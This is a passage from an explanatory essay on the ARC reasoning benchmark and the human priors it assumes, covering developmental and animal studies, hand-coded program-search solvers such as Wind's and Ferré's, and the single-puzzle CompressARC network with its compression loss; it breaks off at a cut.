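Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam tried the puzzles. On the 3 by 3 puzzles, children aged three to five got 17.2% right. The score rose to 49.8% at ages six to eight, 73.9% at nine to eleven, and 80.4% at twelve and over. Up to the age of eight, the most common mistake was copying all or part of one of the grids. The museum was noisy, the instructions varied, and some parents helped, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But help from parents would have raised the youngest children's score, so it can't explain why that score was so low.

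*KiVA* (2024), a set of visual analogies with a version for young children, suggests the same conclusion. Ten children also tried the adult version, and none did better than chance.

Young children may fail because they are looking for the wrong thing. Psychologists often test reasoning about relations by showing a pair of pictures, such as two identical circles, and asking which other pair goes with it. The right choice might be two identical squares. People over five do much better at this than younger children or other animals. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *You cannot find what you are not looking for*, argue that such gaps sometimes come entirely from differences in inductive biases, meaning what each group tends to look for, rather than differences in ability. On this view, a four-year-old who copies the grid may know what an object is but not expect the answer to depend on a relation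 between two grids. That expectation is also a prior, and Chollet's list doesn't include it.

Two of the museum puzzles had more than one valid answer, so they tested which rule people prefer. A solver could use the idea of inside and outside, or could delete certain rows or columns. Of 141 correct human answers, 115 used inside and outside, compared with one of the seven correct answers from language models. Seven answers are too few to say much about the models, which dated from 2023 and early 2024. But people mostly agree about which rule is the natural one, even when the demonstration leaves the choice open.

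### A video game that hides what players know

Because researchers cannot take away an adult's knowledge of objects, they can instead draw a game in which that knowledge is useless. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) did this with a small platform game. The player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, and take a key to a door, but has to work all this out from the screen. Dubey and colleagues redrew the game in several ways, keeping the layout and the shortest route to the door the same. For each version they recruited 120 new players, who had up to 30 minutes.

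| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
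| The same, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ordinary-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Dubey and colleagues made two further versions, one with the whole screen turned on its side, so that things fell sideways, and one with the arrow keys reversed. Each change raised the average time to about three minutes.

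The decoy version shows how much it helps just to know that something is an object. With plain blocks, players can't tell a key from a spike, but they can see that a block stands out and go to look at it. The decoys remove that clue too, and the time rises from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. Knowing that similar-looking things behave alike helped nearly as much. More specific knowledge, such as what a key is for, mattered less. Misleading pictures slowed players down more than plain blocks did, so a wrong assumption can be worse than none.

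With all the clues hidden, people wandered almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard the game was.

The redrawn games might have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The full game was too hard for the agent, so they used a smaller one. In an early test with two versions of this smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 without them. The agent needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or the look of walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when every platform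 and ladder had a different texture. Dubey and colleagues think this is because the agent used a convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image in similar ways. If so, the agent's designers had built one of the human priors into it.

Players recruited in the same way took about eleven times as long, on average, when they couldn't use what they knew about objects. This is good evidence for the efficiency claim but no evidence for the necessity claim, since some people finished even the hardest version.

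The experiment also explains only part of the gap between people and the agent. Without the pictures, people still needed about 600 times fewer key presses than the agent did. This may be because the redrawing left other assumptions intact, such as that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a figure left, and that a game has a goal. Or people may have a better way of learning. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

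The experiment also can't show which priors are innate, because redrawing the game keeps players from using both innate knowledge and learned knowledge, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire the priors in about the order of their importance in the game. Infants have some notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. Only at about eighteen months or later do they learn to recognise particular objects quickly and to tell a safe step from a cliff. But this match involves only a few items, and knowledge acquired early could matter more simply because people have had longer to practise using it.

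Priors can also make people perform worse. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed thirty people a robot and a princess, with extra rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

One could try the same kind of experiment on ARC by rearranging the cells of every grid according to one fixed scramble. The demonstrations would contain the same amount of information, but the cells of an object would no longer touch. People would probably solve very few of these puzzles, while a solver with no assumptions about which cells belong together would do as well as before.

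### Are the priors innate?

Some of the best-known evidence that core knowledge doesn't come from school is from studies of the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language has few number words. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) found that Munduruku speakers could compare and add approximate quantities well beyond the numbers they had words for, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. In *Core Knowledge of Geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2006) showed Munduruku participants sets of six pictures and asked them to point out the odd one. They were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-sixth for guessing. They did well with straight lines, parallels and right angles, but badly at judging how one shape had been turned or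 flipped into another.

So people can acquire approximate number and basic geometry without school. But the Munduruku grow up among objects and paths like everyone else, so these tests cannot separate innate knowledge from early learning. People with little schooling found exact numbers up to about ten, reflection and rotation hard, and all three are on Chollet's list of priors for ARC.

Newborns have had almost no time to learn, but they are difficult to test. Kellman and Spelke found that four-month-olds see a half-hidden moving rod as one object. In *Newborn and older infants' perception of partly occluded objects*, Slater, Morison and colleagues (1990) found that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen two separate pieces. This suggested that infants learn in their first months to assume the visible parts are connected, but newborns did see a single object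 when Valenza, Leo and colleagues (2006) used jerky motion in *Perceptual completion in newborn human infants*. The newborns in the 1990 study may have already had this assumption but seen too poorly for the test to reveal it.

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick has ever seen. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped from one place to another whenever they were out of view. The chicks saw thousands of these jumps and never saw an object behave normally behind a screen. They still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they had gone, just like chicks raised with normal objects. It's hard to see how they could have learned this from experience that always contradicted it. The result shows that evolution can build in an assumption of this kind,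 but I would not apply it directly to people, since chicks walk and feed themselves within hours of hatching and human babies are helpless for months.

Other work with chicks supports learning as the explanation. Chicks raised with a single object can recognise it from angles they have never seen, which looks like another innate ability. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, simulated what such chicks see as they move around and trained general-purpose neural networks on the images. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so a very general learning method and a small amount of the right experience were enough. So an ability that appears early, even in a very bare environment, need not be innate. For human infants, Moore and Lewkowicz's complaint still stands. Showing that a four-month-old knows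 something does not explain how the infant came to know it.

In geometry, however, people seem to differ from other primates. Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, asked people and baboons to find the odd shape among several four-sided figures. People found this easier when the shapes were regular, like squares, than when they had no equal sides or right angles. This was true of French adults, French kindergarten children, and Himba adults in Namibia who had little or no schooling. Baboons learned the task but did no better with regular shapes.

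This is a problem for Chollet's view that the priors are old and that other primates have most of them. If the baboon result is right, a prior that is very important in ARC either evolved recently or is something people learn and baboons don't. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025), however, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder found that the two crows they tested did show the human pattern. Learning may also be able to produce it. In *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024), Campbell, Kumar and colleagues found that networks trained on very large datasets respond to regular shapes in a much more human-like way than earlier networks did. But those datasets contain many things that people drew and built, so the networks may have learned a human preference from them.

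The case for innateness is strongest for object permanence, fairly good for approximate number, and weakest for exact counting and for rotating and reflecting shapes.

### What adults have learned since

If some of ARC's priors are learned, adults may succeed largely because of school, games and years of looking at diagrams. Chollet and colleagues looked for signs of this in their tests of ARC-AGI-2 by asking participants about their jobs, their experience with programming and mathematics, and their skill at puzzles. They found no clear relationship between these and performance, which is decent evidence that specialist training doesn't help with the tasks. But comparing participants can't show the effect of experience they all shared, and nearly all of them had presumably been to school, used a computer and seen pictures of something before and after a change.

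The results for children suggest that these shared advantages are large. Between the ages of about four and twelve, the score on the simplest museum puzzles rose from 17% to 80%. Core knowledge that children already have at four can't account for the rise by itself. Over those years, brains mature, working memory grows, and children learn to read, count and follow the conventions of a printed exercise. The museum study can't separate the effects of these changes. Separating them would require giving ARC puzzles to adults who never went to school, and I know of no study that has done this.

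In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) showed unfamiliar patterns to children in the United States and to Tsimane' children in the Bolivian Amazon, some of whom had no formal schooling. The children had to extend each pattern to new symbols and new lengths without being told whether they were right. In both groups, the children's answers shared the abstract structure of the examples, and computer models of the answers suggested that the children had worked out rules rather than relying on simple associations.

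So children don't need school to look for a rule in a few examples and apply it to something new. But this is evidence of a general ability to find rules, not of knowledge of particular facts about objects, number and space. Chollet would count that ability as part of intelligence itself, not as one of his priors.

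## Program search with core knowledge written in by hand

In ARC's early years, the best solvers searched through programs in a language designed for the puzzles, much as Chollet had proposed in 2019. Programmers wrote any assumptions about objects, number and geometry into the solvers by hand. The solvers learned nothing from human text and had no representation of people.

### The winner of the 2020 contest

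Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests, ran the first ARC competition in 2020. Johan Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won it by solving about 20% of the private set. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023) counts 142 hand-coded operations and 10,000 lines of code in Wind's program. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry that used deep learning scored above 1%, and that the language model GPT-3 got 0% on the public evaluation set.

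A solver of this type applies a chain of operations to the input grid. In an example from *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025), coloured lines divide the input into quarters, and the top left quarter contains a shape. Four operations produce the output: crop the grid to that quarter, recolour the shape in the main colour of the input, mirror the result to the right, and mirror it downwards.

A program cannot easily detect partial progress. After the first operation, the grid has the wrong size and colour, and looks no more like the answer than many useless grids do. Most solvers therefore build a whole chain before comparing its result with the demonstrated output. With 142 operations, there are about 400 million chains of four and 58 billion of five. Wind's program stopped at chains of four and still computed millions of grids for each puzzle.

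Most other solvers with hand-written languages scored below 10%. Ferré thinks Wind's program did better largely because it made a large collection of pieces from the input grids and stacked them in layers to form the output. If an output shows a shape next to its mirror image, for instance, two short chains can each supply one piece, so no single chain has to produce the whole picture.

Other teams in 2020 solved different puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) found that 49% of the private set had been solved by at least one team, and that all these teams had used some form of brute-force program search. It concluded that many ARC-AGI-1 tasks give little information about general intelligence. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts that, for ARC-AGI-2, the organisers removed or redesigned tasks that were too easy to solve by brute-force search.

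None of these solvers reached 49% on its own. Chollet and colleagues describe that figure as what a simple strategy could score by combining all the 2020 entries, but a combined solver would also have to choose among the teams' conflicting answers, with only a few attempts per puzzle. The best single brute-force program they know of, by Agnis Liukis, scored 40%. Even that score may be slightly inflated, because people have submitted about 10,000 entries to the same 100 private puzzles, and some methods may have been fitted to those puzzles by trial and error.

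*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* describes these solvers as a reminder that "search can compensate for weak learned priors". The solvers did lack trained priors, but a list of 142 operations chosen for ARC is itself a very strong prior.

### What the commands contain

Chollet and colleagues report that progress after 2020 came mainly from better domain-specific languages, and they single out one by Michael Hodel. Hodel won the next contest, ARCathon 2022, with 6%, well below Wind's score, although Ferré says both contests used the same private set. A good language evidently isn't enough if the search through it is weaker.

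Ferré has published the commands in his solver's language, and most of them fit Chollet's groups. The table sorts a sample of them.

| Group | Examples of commands |
|---|---|
| Objects | Divide a grid into objects; find an object's border, interior or surroundings; separate its position from its shape |
| Number | Add or subtract up to 3; multiply or divide by 2 or 3; count the items in a list; find the most common item |
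| Geometry | Rotate or reflect; complete a symmetrical pattern; take a half or a quarter of a grid; recognise a straight segment |
| None of these | Swap two colours; combine shapes by logical operations; reverse a list; replace every cell of one colour with a copy of the whole grid |

Ferré's list contains nothing about goals or agents. This fits Chollet's remark that a solver might not need the goal prior, at least for the puzzles that Ferré's program can solve.

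The commands in the last row come from programming and from the puzzles themselves, and infants are unlikely to have them. Some of the geometrical commands don't come easily to people either. Ferré cites a study by Johnson and colleagues in which people had the most trouble with ARC puzzles based on symmetries, such as rotation, or on logic, such as marking the cells filled in exactly one of two grids. These puzzles are the easiest for solvers that transform whole grids. So the hand-picked commands include some that people don't find natural.

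### Grids described as objects

When people explain an ARC puzzle, they usually describe the input grid and then say how to make the output from it. Sébastien Ferré, a computer scientist at the University of Rennes, designed a solver whose rules have the same form. The first part of a rule describes the input, leaving blanks for whatever varies, such as the colour of a square. The second part describes the output and can refer to the values that fill those blanks.

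Ferré's solver chooses among rules by description length. It looks for the rule *M* that minimises

$$L(M) + \alpha \, L(D \mid M),$$

where *L(M)* is the length of the rule in bits and *L(D | M)* is the number of bits needed to fill in its blanks and correct any wrong cells. The factor α counts each demonstration as if the solver had seen it many times, ten in the 2023 version and a hundred in the 2025 one. This is a considerable departure from a plain preference for short rules. Ferré added it because three small grids would otherwise seldom justify a rule complicated enough to be right.

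In one puzzle Ferré works through, each input shows a small square inside a larger one of another colour, on a black background. The output is the larger square without the background and with the two colours swapped. The solver starts with only the rule "some grid becomes some grid". At each step, it tries many additions to the rule and keeps the one that shortens the total length most. Ferré scales this length to start at 2, with inputs and outputs counting equally.

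| Added to the rule | Total afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.000 |
| Input and output each have a background of one colour | 0.272 |
| The input contains a rectangle, and so does the output | 0.101 |
| The output grid is the size of that input rectangle | 0.079 |
| A second rectangle lies on top of the first in the input | 0.070 |
| The output's rectangle is the second one, in the colour of the first | 0.045 |
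| The output's background has the colour of the second one | 0.032 |
| Its position is the second one's position minus the first one's | 0.020 |
| The input rectangles are solid and the input background is black | 0.019 |

In the first demonstration, the large square is red and begins at row 1, column 3, counting from zero. The small one is yellow and begins at row 2, column 4. Subtracting the large square's position from the small one's gives row 1, column 1, which is the small square's position in the output. By the end, the rule determines the outputs completely, so encoding them takes no further bits. A final stage removes conditions that make no difference to the answer, such as the condition that the background be black, so that the rule also works on grids that don't meet them.

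Almost nine-tenths of the saving came from identifying the backgrounds, which hardly requires a concept of objects. But a rule that covered only the backgrounds would predict nothing useful. The puzzle is about the relations between the two squares, and these saved very little by comparison. The solver's preference for short descriptions led it to these relations only because its language already had rectangles, layers and positions to relate.

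Ferré's solver also uses description length to decide what counts as an object. It compares several ways of dividing up a grid and keeps those that give the shortest descriptions, so the programmer doesn't have to choose one in advance. Preferring short descriptions sometimes made up for concepts the solver lacked. In some puzzles, people's explanations referred to the most common colour. The solver's rule instead used the object it described first, which was the largest because describing that one saved the most bits.

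The solver has improved since 2023, but it remains behind Wind's older program, which Ferré ran again on the public puzzles.

| Solver | Training tasks | Public evaluation set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferré, 2023 | 24.0% | 5.75% | 2% |
| Ferré, 2025 | 32.1% | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| Wind, 2020 | 44.7% | 30.8% | 20.6% |

### AlexNot

In brute-force search, the programmer's knowledge determines which operations are available but gives little guidance on which to try first. AlexNot, a 2026 solver, also uses such knowledge to direct the search. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built it to test how far a solver can get without neural networks.

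*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a solver with three components that correspond to the title. The aim is compression, which means finding the programs that best compress the demonstrations. AlexNot looks for these programs with an evolutionary search, a method that repeatedly changes a collection of candidates and favours the more successful ones as starting points for further changes. Pattern-matchers based on "core knowledge priors" guide the search towards programs that seem promising for the given grids. AlexNot produces a range of answers weighted by their estimated probability, and a person can read the reasoning behind each one.

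Core knowledge can also be written into the scoring of failed attempts. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* does this in FairlySymbolic, another evolutionary solver, which gives a program partial credit for features such as the right number of objects, the right colours or the right spatial arrangement. A nearly correct program therefore scores better than one that is far off, even though both would fail under ARC's own scoring. This gives the search some of the feedback that a brute-force solver lacks partway through a chain. FairlySymbolic also evolves the code that divides grids into parts together with the program that uses those parts, so part of its language is specific to each puzzle.

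AlexNot solved the equivalent of 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, or 13.33%. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035, which made it more than 5,000 times cheaper to run than the winners of the 2025 competition. Case and Danger describe its score as on a par with the competition's top three, which is generous. Chollet and colleagues report that those three scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% on the private set, so AlexNot roughly matched only third place. Its developers could also have looked at the public puzzles, but not at the private ones. Still, the result is good for a program without a neural network, because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had tried to exclude puzzles that brute force could solve.

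Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that came first in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private set. If the two figures are comparable, AlexNot added 7.5 points, so it must solve some puzzles that NVARC gets wrong. Chollet and colleagues similarly reported in 2024 that program search and networks that produce the answer directly solved noticeably different sets of tasks.

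The method also works outside grids. Case and Danger used a second version, AlexNot-ODE, to rediscover differential equations in physics, biology and business from a small number of noisy measurements. Ferré adapted his solver to fill in spreadsheet columns by changing its patterns, functions and description lengths. In both cases, the general search and compression methods carried over, but the vocabulary had to change. This suggests that most of what these programs assume about ARC in particular is in their vocabulary and, for AlexNot, its pattern-matchers.

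AlexNot runs without any learned model, but Case and Danger used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the code and research. Some of the program's assumptions may therefore have come from a network trained on human text.

### Missing commands or too little search?

These solvers still failed on most ARC puzzles. A solver can fail because it finds a rule that fits the demonstrations but is wrong, or because it finds no fitting rule at all. Ferré reports that on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the 2025 solver found a fitting rule for 69, and for 57 of those the rule also gave the right answer on the test. So only 12 failures came from picking the wrong rule, and in the other 329 the solver found no fitting rule.

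This result favours the hand-written priors. The usual argument for priors is that examples alone don't determine the rule, and in Ferré's language the rule the search found was usually the intended one. When his solver failed, it was usually because it found no rule, either because the language could not express one or because the search did not reach it.

Some evidence suggests that the language limits the solver more than the search does. The 2023 version solved no more puzzles when Ferré doubled its time limit from one minute to two. Keeping three candidate rules at each step instead of one didn't help either. Ferré inferred that a minute was about enough for the puzzles the solver could solve.

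But both of these tests extended a search that always picks the step that immediately shortens the description most, and a rule can depend on a step that doesn't shorten it by itself. Splitting a position into its row and column is such a step, so the search skipped it even when the next step needed only the row. Ferré had to let the solver make the two steps together. The 2025 version also explores more than one path through the possible rules. Its score on the evaluation set was more than twice as high, but Ferré had added many new commands by then, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better search.

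Wind's program is a useful comparison because its operations and search were so different from those of Ferré's. Wind's program got 117 of the evaluation puzzles completely right, and Ferré's got 59. Both solved 43 of the same puzzles, when about 17 would be expected by chance. Together they solved 133, or a third of the set. If each program had mainly lacked commands that the other had, we would expect less overlap and a larger total. Some puzzles seem to be easy for any program search, and most of the others seem to be hard for both programs, probably because their rules are long.

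Hodel also wrote code that produces new examples of all 400 training tasks, so a person who understands those tasks can express each of them as a program. Finding the program without a person is the difficult part, and adding commands can make it harder because it enlarges the search. Chollet and colleagues say that brute force cannot reach complex programs because of this combinatorial explosion.

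In a sense, the two explanations describe the same shortage. If a solver tries programs in order of length, it reaches a rule of *L* bits after at most roughly 2<sup>*L*</sup> attempts. A new command that shortens the rule by ten bits saves about as much time as a computer a thousand times faster. But the command also makes other rules slightly longer, because the solver has more commands to tell apart. It is therefore worth adding only if enough puzzles use it. Chollet and colleagues accordingly conclude that a score reflects both the method and the amount of computing used.

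Judging from these results, the solvers probably had many of the right concepts but too little sense of which ones to combine on a given puzzle. That sense is also a prior, of the kind AlexNot's pattern-matchers supply, but Chollet's list of facts about objects, number, geometry and goals doesn't include it.

### What the designers had already seen

These solvers support the efficiency claim, that a learner needs human priors to learn from a few examples. With no training and about three demonstrations per puzzle, they solved a substantial share of ARC-AGI-1 when neural networks solved almost none. They provide no evidence for the necessity claim, because none of these comparisons includes a solver with the same search but no human priors.

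The term "core knowledge" also doesn't fully describe what these programs were given. Ferré points out that "training tasks" is a misleading name, because the tasks are meant to train the developers. He studied them before choosing his program's commands, as ARC's rules allow, and says he never looked at the evaluation tasks. Under Chollet's definition, everything in the finished program counts as a prior, but some of it comes from the programmer's experience with ARC.

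With three attempts, people scored 16% lower, in relative terms, on the public evaluation set than on the training tasks. Wind's program scored 31% lower and Ferré's 53% lower. If the evaluation tasks were simply harder for everyone, we might expect similar drops, so part of the difference may be due to the programs' languages suiting the training tasks, which their designers had read. It could also come from longer rules in the evaluation tasks, which hinder a program search more than a person.

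But Ferré's additions also helped with tasks outside the training set. Between 2023 and 2025, his score rose by about a third on the training tasks and by about 160% on the evaluation tasks he hadn't looked at. Most of the additions were fairly general, such as ways to handle lists of objects and to crop one grid out of another.

So a person who has read several hundred ARC puzzles can write down assumptions that also apply to new ones. It is less clear whether an infant's assumptions would work as well. A better test would be to have someone who has never seen an ARC puzzle write a language based on Spelke and Kinzler's account of core knowledge.

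## CompressARC: a network trained on a single puzzle

Wind and Ferré gave their solvers long lists of commands. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University describe CompressARC, a neural network with no such list. It has only 76,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. Since it has no earlier experience, everything it assumes about a puzzle must be in its design, where we can look for it.

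### Compression in place of program search

Liao and Gu start from code golf, a game in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. Here, the program must print every ARC puzzle in full, but it can print any grids in place of the missing answers. A program that lists every cell would be very long. A shorter one has to exploit patterns in the grids, and the shortest way to fill in the missing answers is probably to continue those patterns. Liao and Gu therefore take the answers that the shortest program prints as their best guess.

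Nobody can search through all possible programs, so they fixed most of the program in advance and left gaps in it. For each puzzle, the program goes through three steps:

1. It draws a block of random numbers, called *z*.
2. It feeds *z* into a neural network, which gives a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the blank one.
3. It draws the colours at random according to those probabilities.

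A number called the seed determines everything a random number generator produces, so trying seeds until one works can make step 3 print the known grids exactly. If one seed in a thousand works, writing it down takes about ten bits, and if one in a million works, about twenty. The better the network predicts the known grids, the shorter this seed can be. The seed for step 1 can similarly be chosen to steer *z* towards useful values, but more unusual values need a longer seed.

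Trying out seeds would take far too long, so CompressARC never does it. It calculates how long the seeds would be on average and reduces the total by gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, which repeatedly changes all the adjustable numbers a little in the direction that lowers the total. This replaces a search through separate programs with a smooth adjustment. The total, or loss, is

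$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big) \;-\; \sum_{\text{known cells}} \log_2 p(\text{correct colour}).$$

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, counts the bits of information about this particular puzzle that *z* carries. Each number in *z* starts out close to pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and pure noise costs nothing. Training can give the number another mean μ and a smaller standard deviation σ, at a cost of

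$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2}{2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

Fixing a number at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, about as many as naming one of ten colours. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 takes another 3.3 bits.

The second term, the reconstruction error, counts the bits needed to correct the network's predictions. A cell adds one bit if the network gives its true colour a probability of 50%, and 0.014 bits if the probability is 99%. Where grid sizes vary, the network has to predict those as well. The blank grid adds nothing to the loss, because there is no right answer to compare the prediction with.

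The known grids include the inputs, even the test input, so the network has to account for patterns in those too. In *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, mvakde, who developed another small ARC solver, considers this an advantage over most other methods, which only learn to turn inputs into outputs. Test inputs often differ systematically from the demonstrations, for instance by being rotated 90 degrees, and a network that has to describe the test input can learn this difference.

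In practice, the loss only approximates the length of a program. Liao and Gu got better results by giving the second term more weight than the first. They also left the network's weights out of the program's length, although the program would have to contain them, an omission they call "somewhat reckless". A puzzle with three demonstrations and grids of the median size has about 630 known cells, so the network has about 120 free weights for each cell it must reproduce. An ordinary network of that size could memorise the whole puzzle without learning a rule.

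### Colouring the boxes

In one puzzle from ARC's training set, two horizontal and two vertical light blue lines divide a black grid into nine boxes. In the output, the middle box is magenta, the one above it red, the one below it blue, the one to its right green and the one to its left yellow. The corner boxes stay black. The lines are in different places in each demonstration, so the boxes vary in size.

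Liao and Gu recorded what the network drew in the blank grid as training went on:

- After 50 steps, the light blue lines were in the right places and the rest was roughly one average colour.
- After 150 steps, neighbouring cells tended to have similar colours.
- After 200 steps, there were larger patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and black patches in the corners.
- After 350 steps, the four side boxes had the right colours, though with untidy edges. The middle box had only a tinge of magenta.
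- After 1,500 steps, the grid was nearly always right.

The network keeps *z* in 18 tables, indexed by different combinations of example, colour, direction, row and column. By the end of training, 14 of the tables carried no information. Of the remaining four, one marked which rows had light blue lines, and another marked which columns did. The third matched the four colours to the four directions, and the last singled out magenta, the colour of the middle box, and light blue, the colour of the lines.

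This description is short and close to how a person would state the rule. With ten colours, choosing one for each of four directions takes about 13 bits, while specifying every cell of a single 90-cell grid takes about 299. The description gives the positions of the lines and a colour for each direction, and the network computes the rest, including the boxes.

The result also depended on luck, because gradient descent can miss a short description even when the network can express it. The table of colours and directions almost lost its information early on and recovered at around step 200, just as the right colours appeared. In some other runs, one of the four tables lost all its information, and the network then usually failed to find the answer.

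### Scores, and other networks trained on one puzzle

CompressARC trains for 2,000 steps on each puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It keeps the answers it produces during training and submits the two most frequent, giving more weight to those with higher network confidence. It solved 34.75% of the training puzzles and 20% of the public evaluation set. ARC Prize (2025) reports a score of about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

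CompressARC did most of its learning early. Its score on the evaluation set reached 15% after 500 steps and peaked at 21.5% after 1,500. With a thousand guesses per puzzle, it would have scored 33.75%, so for another 55 of the 400 puzzles the network produced the right grid at some point, but too rarely for it to be one of its top two guesses.

For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard network for processing images, on each puzzle's demonstrations. It solved three of the 400 puzzles (0.75%). It could not change the size of a grid, so they counted puzzles that required this as failures. This explains little of the gap between its score and CompressARC's, because the output is the same size as the input in about two-thirds of ARC puzzles. The U-Net lacked both the compression objective and the special architecture, so the comparison does not show which of them accounts for CompressARC's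 higher score.

Other neural networks have been trained only on the puzzle they had to solve, though Liao and Gu knew of none. *ARC-NCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) and *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (Xu and Miikkulainen, 2025) used neural cellular automata, in which every cell of the grid repeatedly updates itself according to its neighbours, and one small network supplies the updating rule for all cells. Both groups left out puzzles in which the grid changes size. Xu and Miikkulainen also left out those with a new colour in the test input.

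The highest score comes from Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. They trained two larger networks, VARC and TRM, from scratch on one puzzle at a time, whereas other researchers normally train these networks on many puzzles first. VARC treats the grids as images, and TRM repeatedly revises its own answer. Both trained on a thousand rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of each puzzle.

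| Network | Puzzles attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 400 evaluation puzzles | 0.75% |
| Guichard and colleagues, five designs | 262 public puzzles | 6.5% to 12.9% |
| Xu and Miikkulainen | 172 training puzzles | 13.4% |
| TRM, no pretraining | 400 evaluation puzzles | 19.6% |
| CompressARC | 400 evaluation puzzles | 20% |
| VARC, no pretraining | 400 evaluation puzzles | 35.5% |

VARC's score weakens the case that CompressARC worked because of compression. VARC has 18 million parameters and no penalty for long descriptions, yet it solved far more puzzles than CompressARC. With only 50 altered versions of each puzzle and much less training, it solved 26% at under two minutes per puzzle, though on a far more powerful processor. The U-Net, which scored 0.75%, also now looks like a weak baseline, since a vision-style network can do much better without seeing any other puzzle.

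The extra versions of each puzzle express the assumption that its rule stays essentially the same when the grids are turned or the colours are swapped. They contain no new facts about the rule. CompressARC has this assumption built into its architecture, while VARC gets it from the training data. But the assumption alone isn't enough. When Liao and Gu tried random alterations with their U-Net, its score on the training puzzles fell from 2.5% to 1%.

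Training on the target puzzle matters even for networks that also train on many others. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that one such network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, gets most of its performance from training on the evaluation puzzles.

### The assumptions in the architecture

CompressARC's network is equivariant, which means that transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. If *f* is the network and *g* is a rotation, a reflection, an exchange of colours or a reordering of the examples, then

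$$f(g \cdot z) = g \cdot f(z).$$

Before training, the network therefore gives a puzzle and its mirror image the same probability. If a puzzle treats left and right differently, as the one with the coloured boxes does, the difference has to come from *z*, which adds bits to the first term of the loss. The number of bits grows with the amount of symmetry the puzzle breaks.

This also helps explain why the network doesn't just memorise the grids. Its weights aren't penalised, but they apply in the same way to every example, and largely in the same way to every colour and position, so they can't by themselves pick out the third cell of the fourth row. Information about particular cells has to go through *z*, and it adds to the penalty, which is measured in bits. So the compression works only because the architecture is symmetrical. In an ordinary network, the weights could store the grids and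 the penalty would have little effect.

Some information seems to escape the penalty. In another puzzle, the solver has to draw the smallest box that contains a red shape. The network had the right answer by step 150. Between steps 600 and 1,000, the table with an entry for every cell lost much of its information, but the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe the weights had memorised the details, using the row and column tables as coordinates.

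Liao and Gu began with a network that had even more symmetry, then broke the symmetries they didn't want one at a time. The first version didn't distinguish between nearby and distant cells, so shuffling the rows of every grid would not have affected it. They had to add the idea that some cells are next to each other. One operation does this by shifting a grid by one cell in each of eight directions. Another takes a running maximum along a line, so that a row reading 0 0 5 0 0 becomes 0 0 5 5 5. This carries information across the grid, which could help the network draw a ray from a cell to the edge. Other operations take averages along a row or column, or turn a weak preference into a definite choice.

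Several further assumptions apply specifically to ARC:

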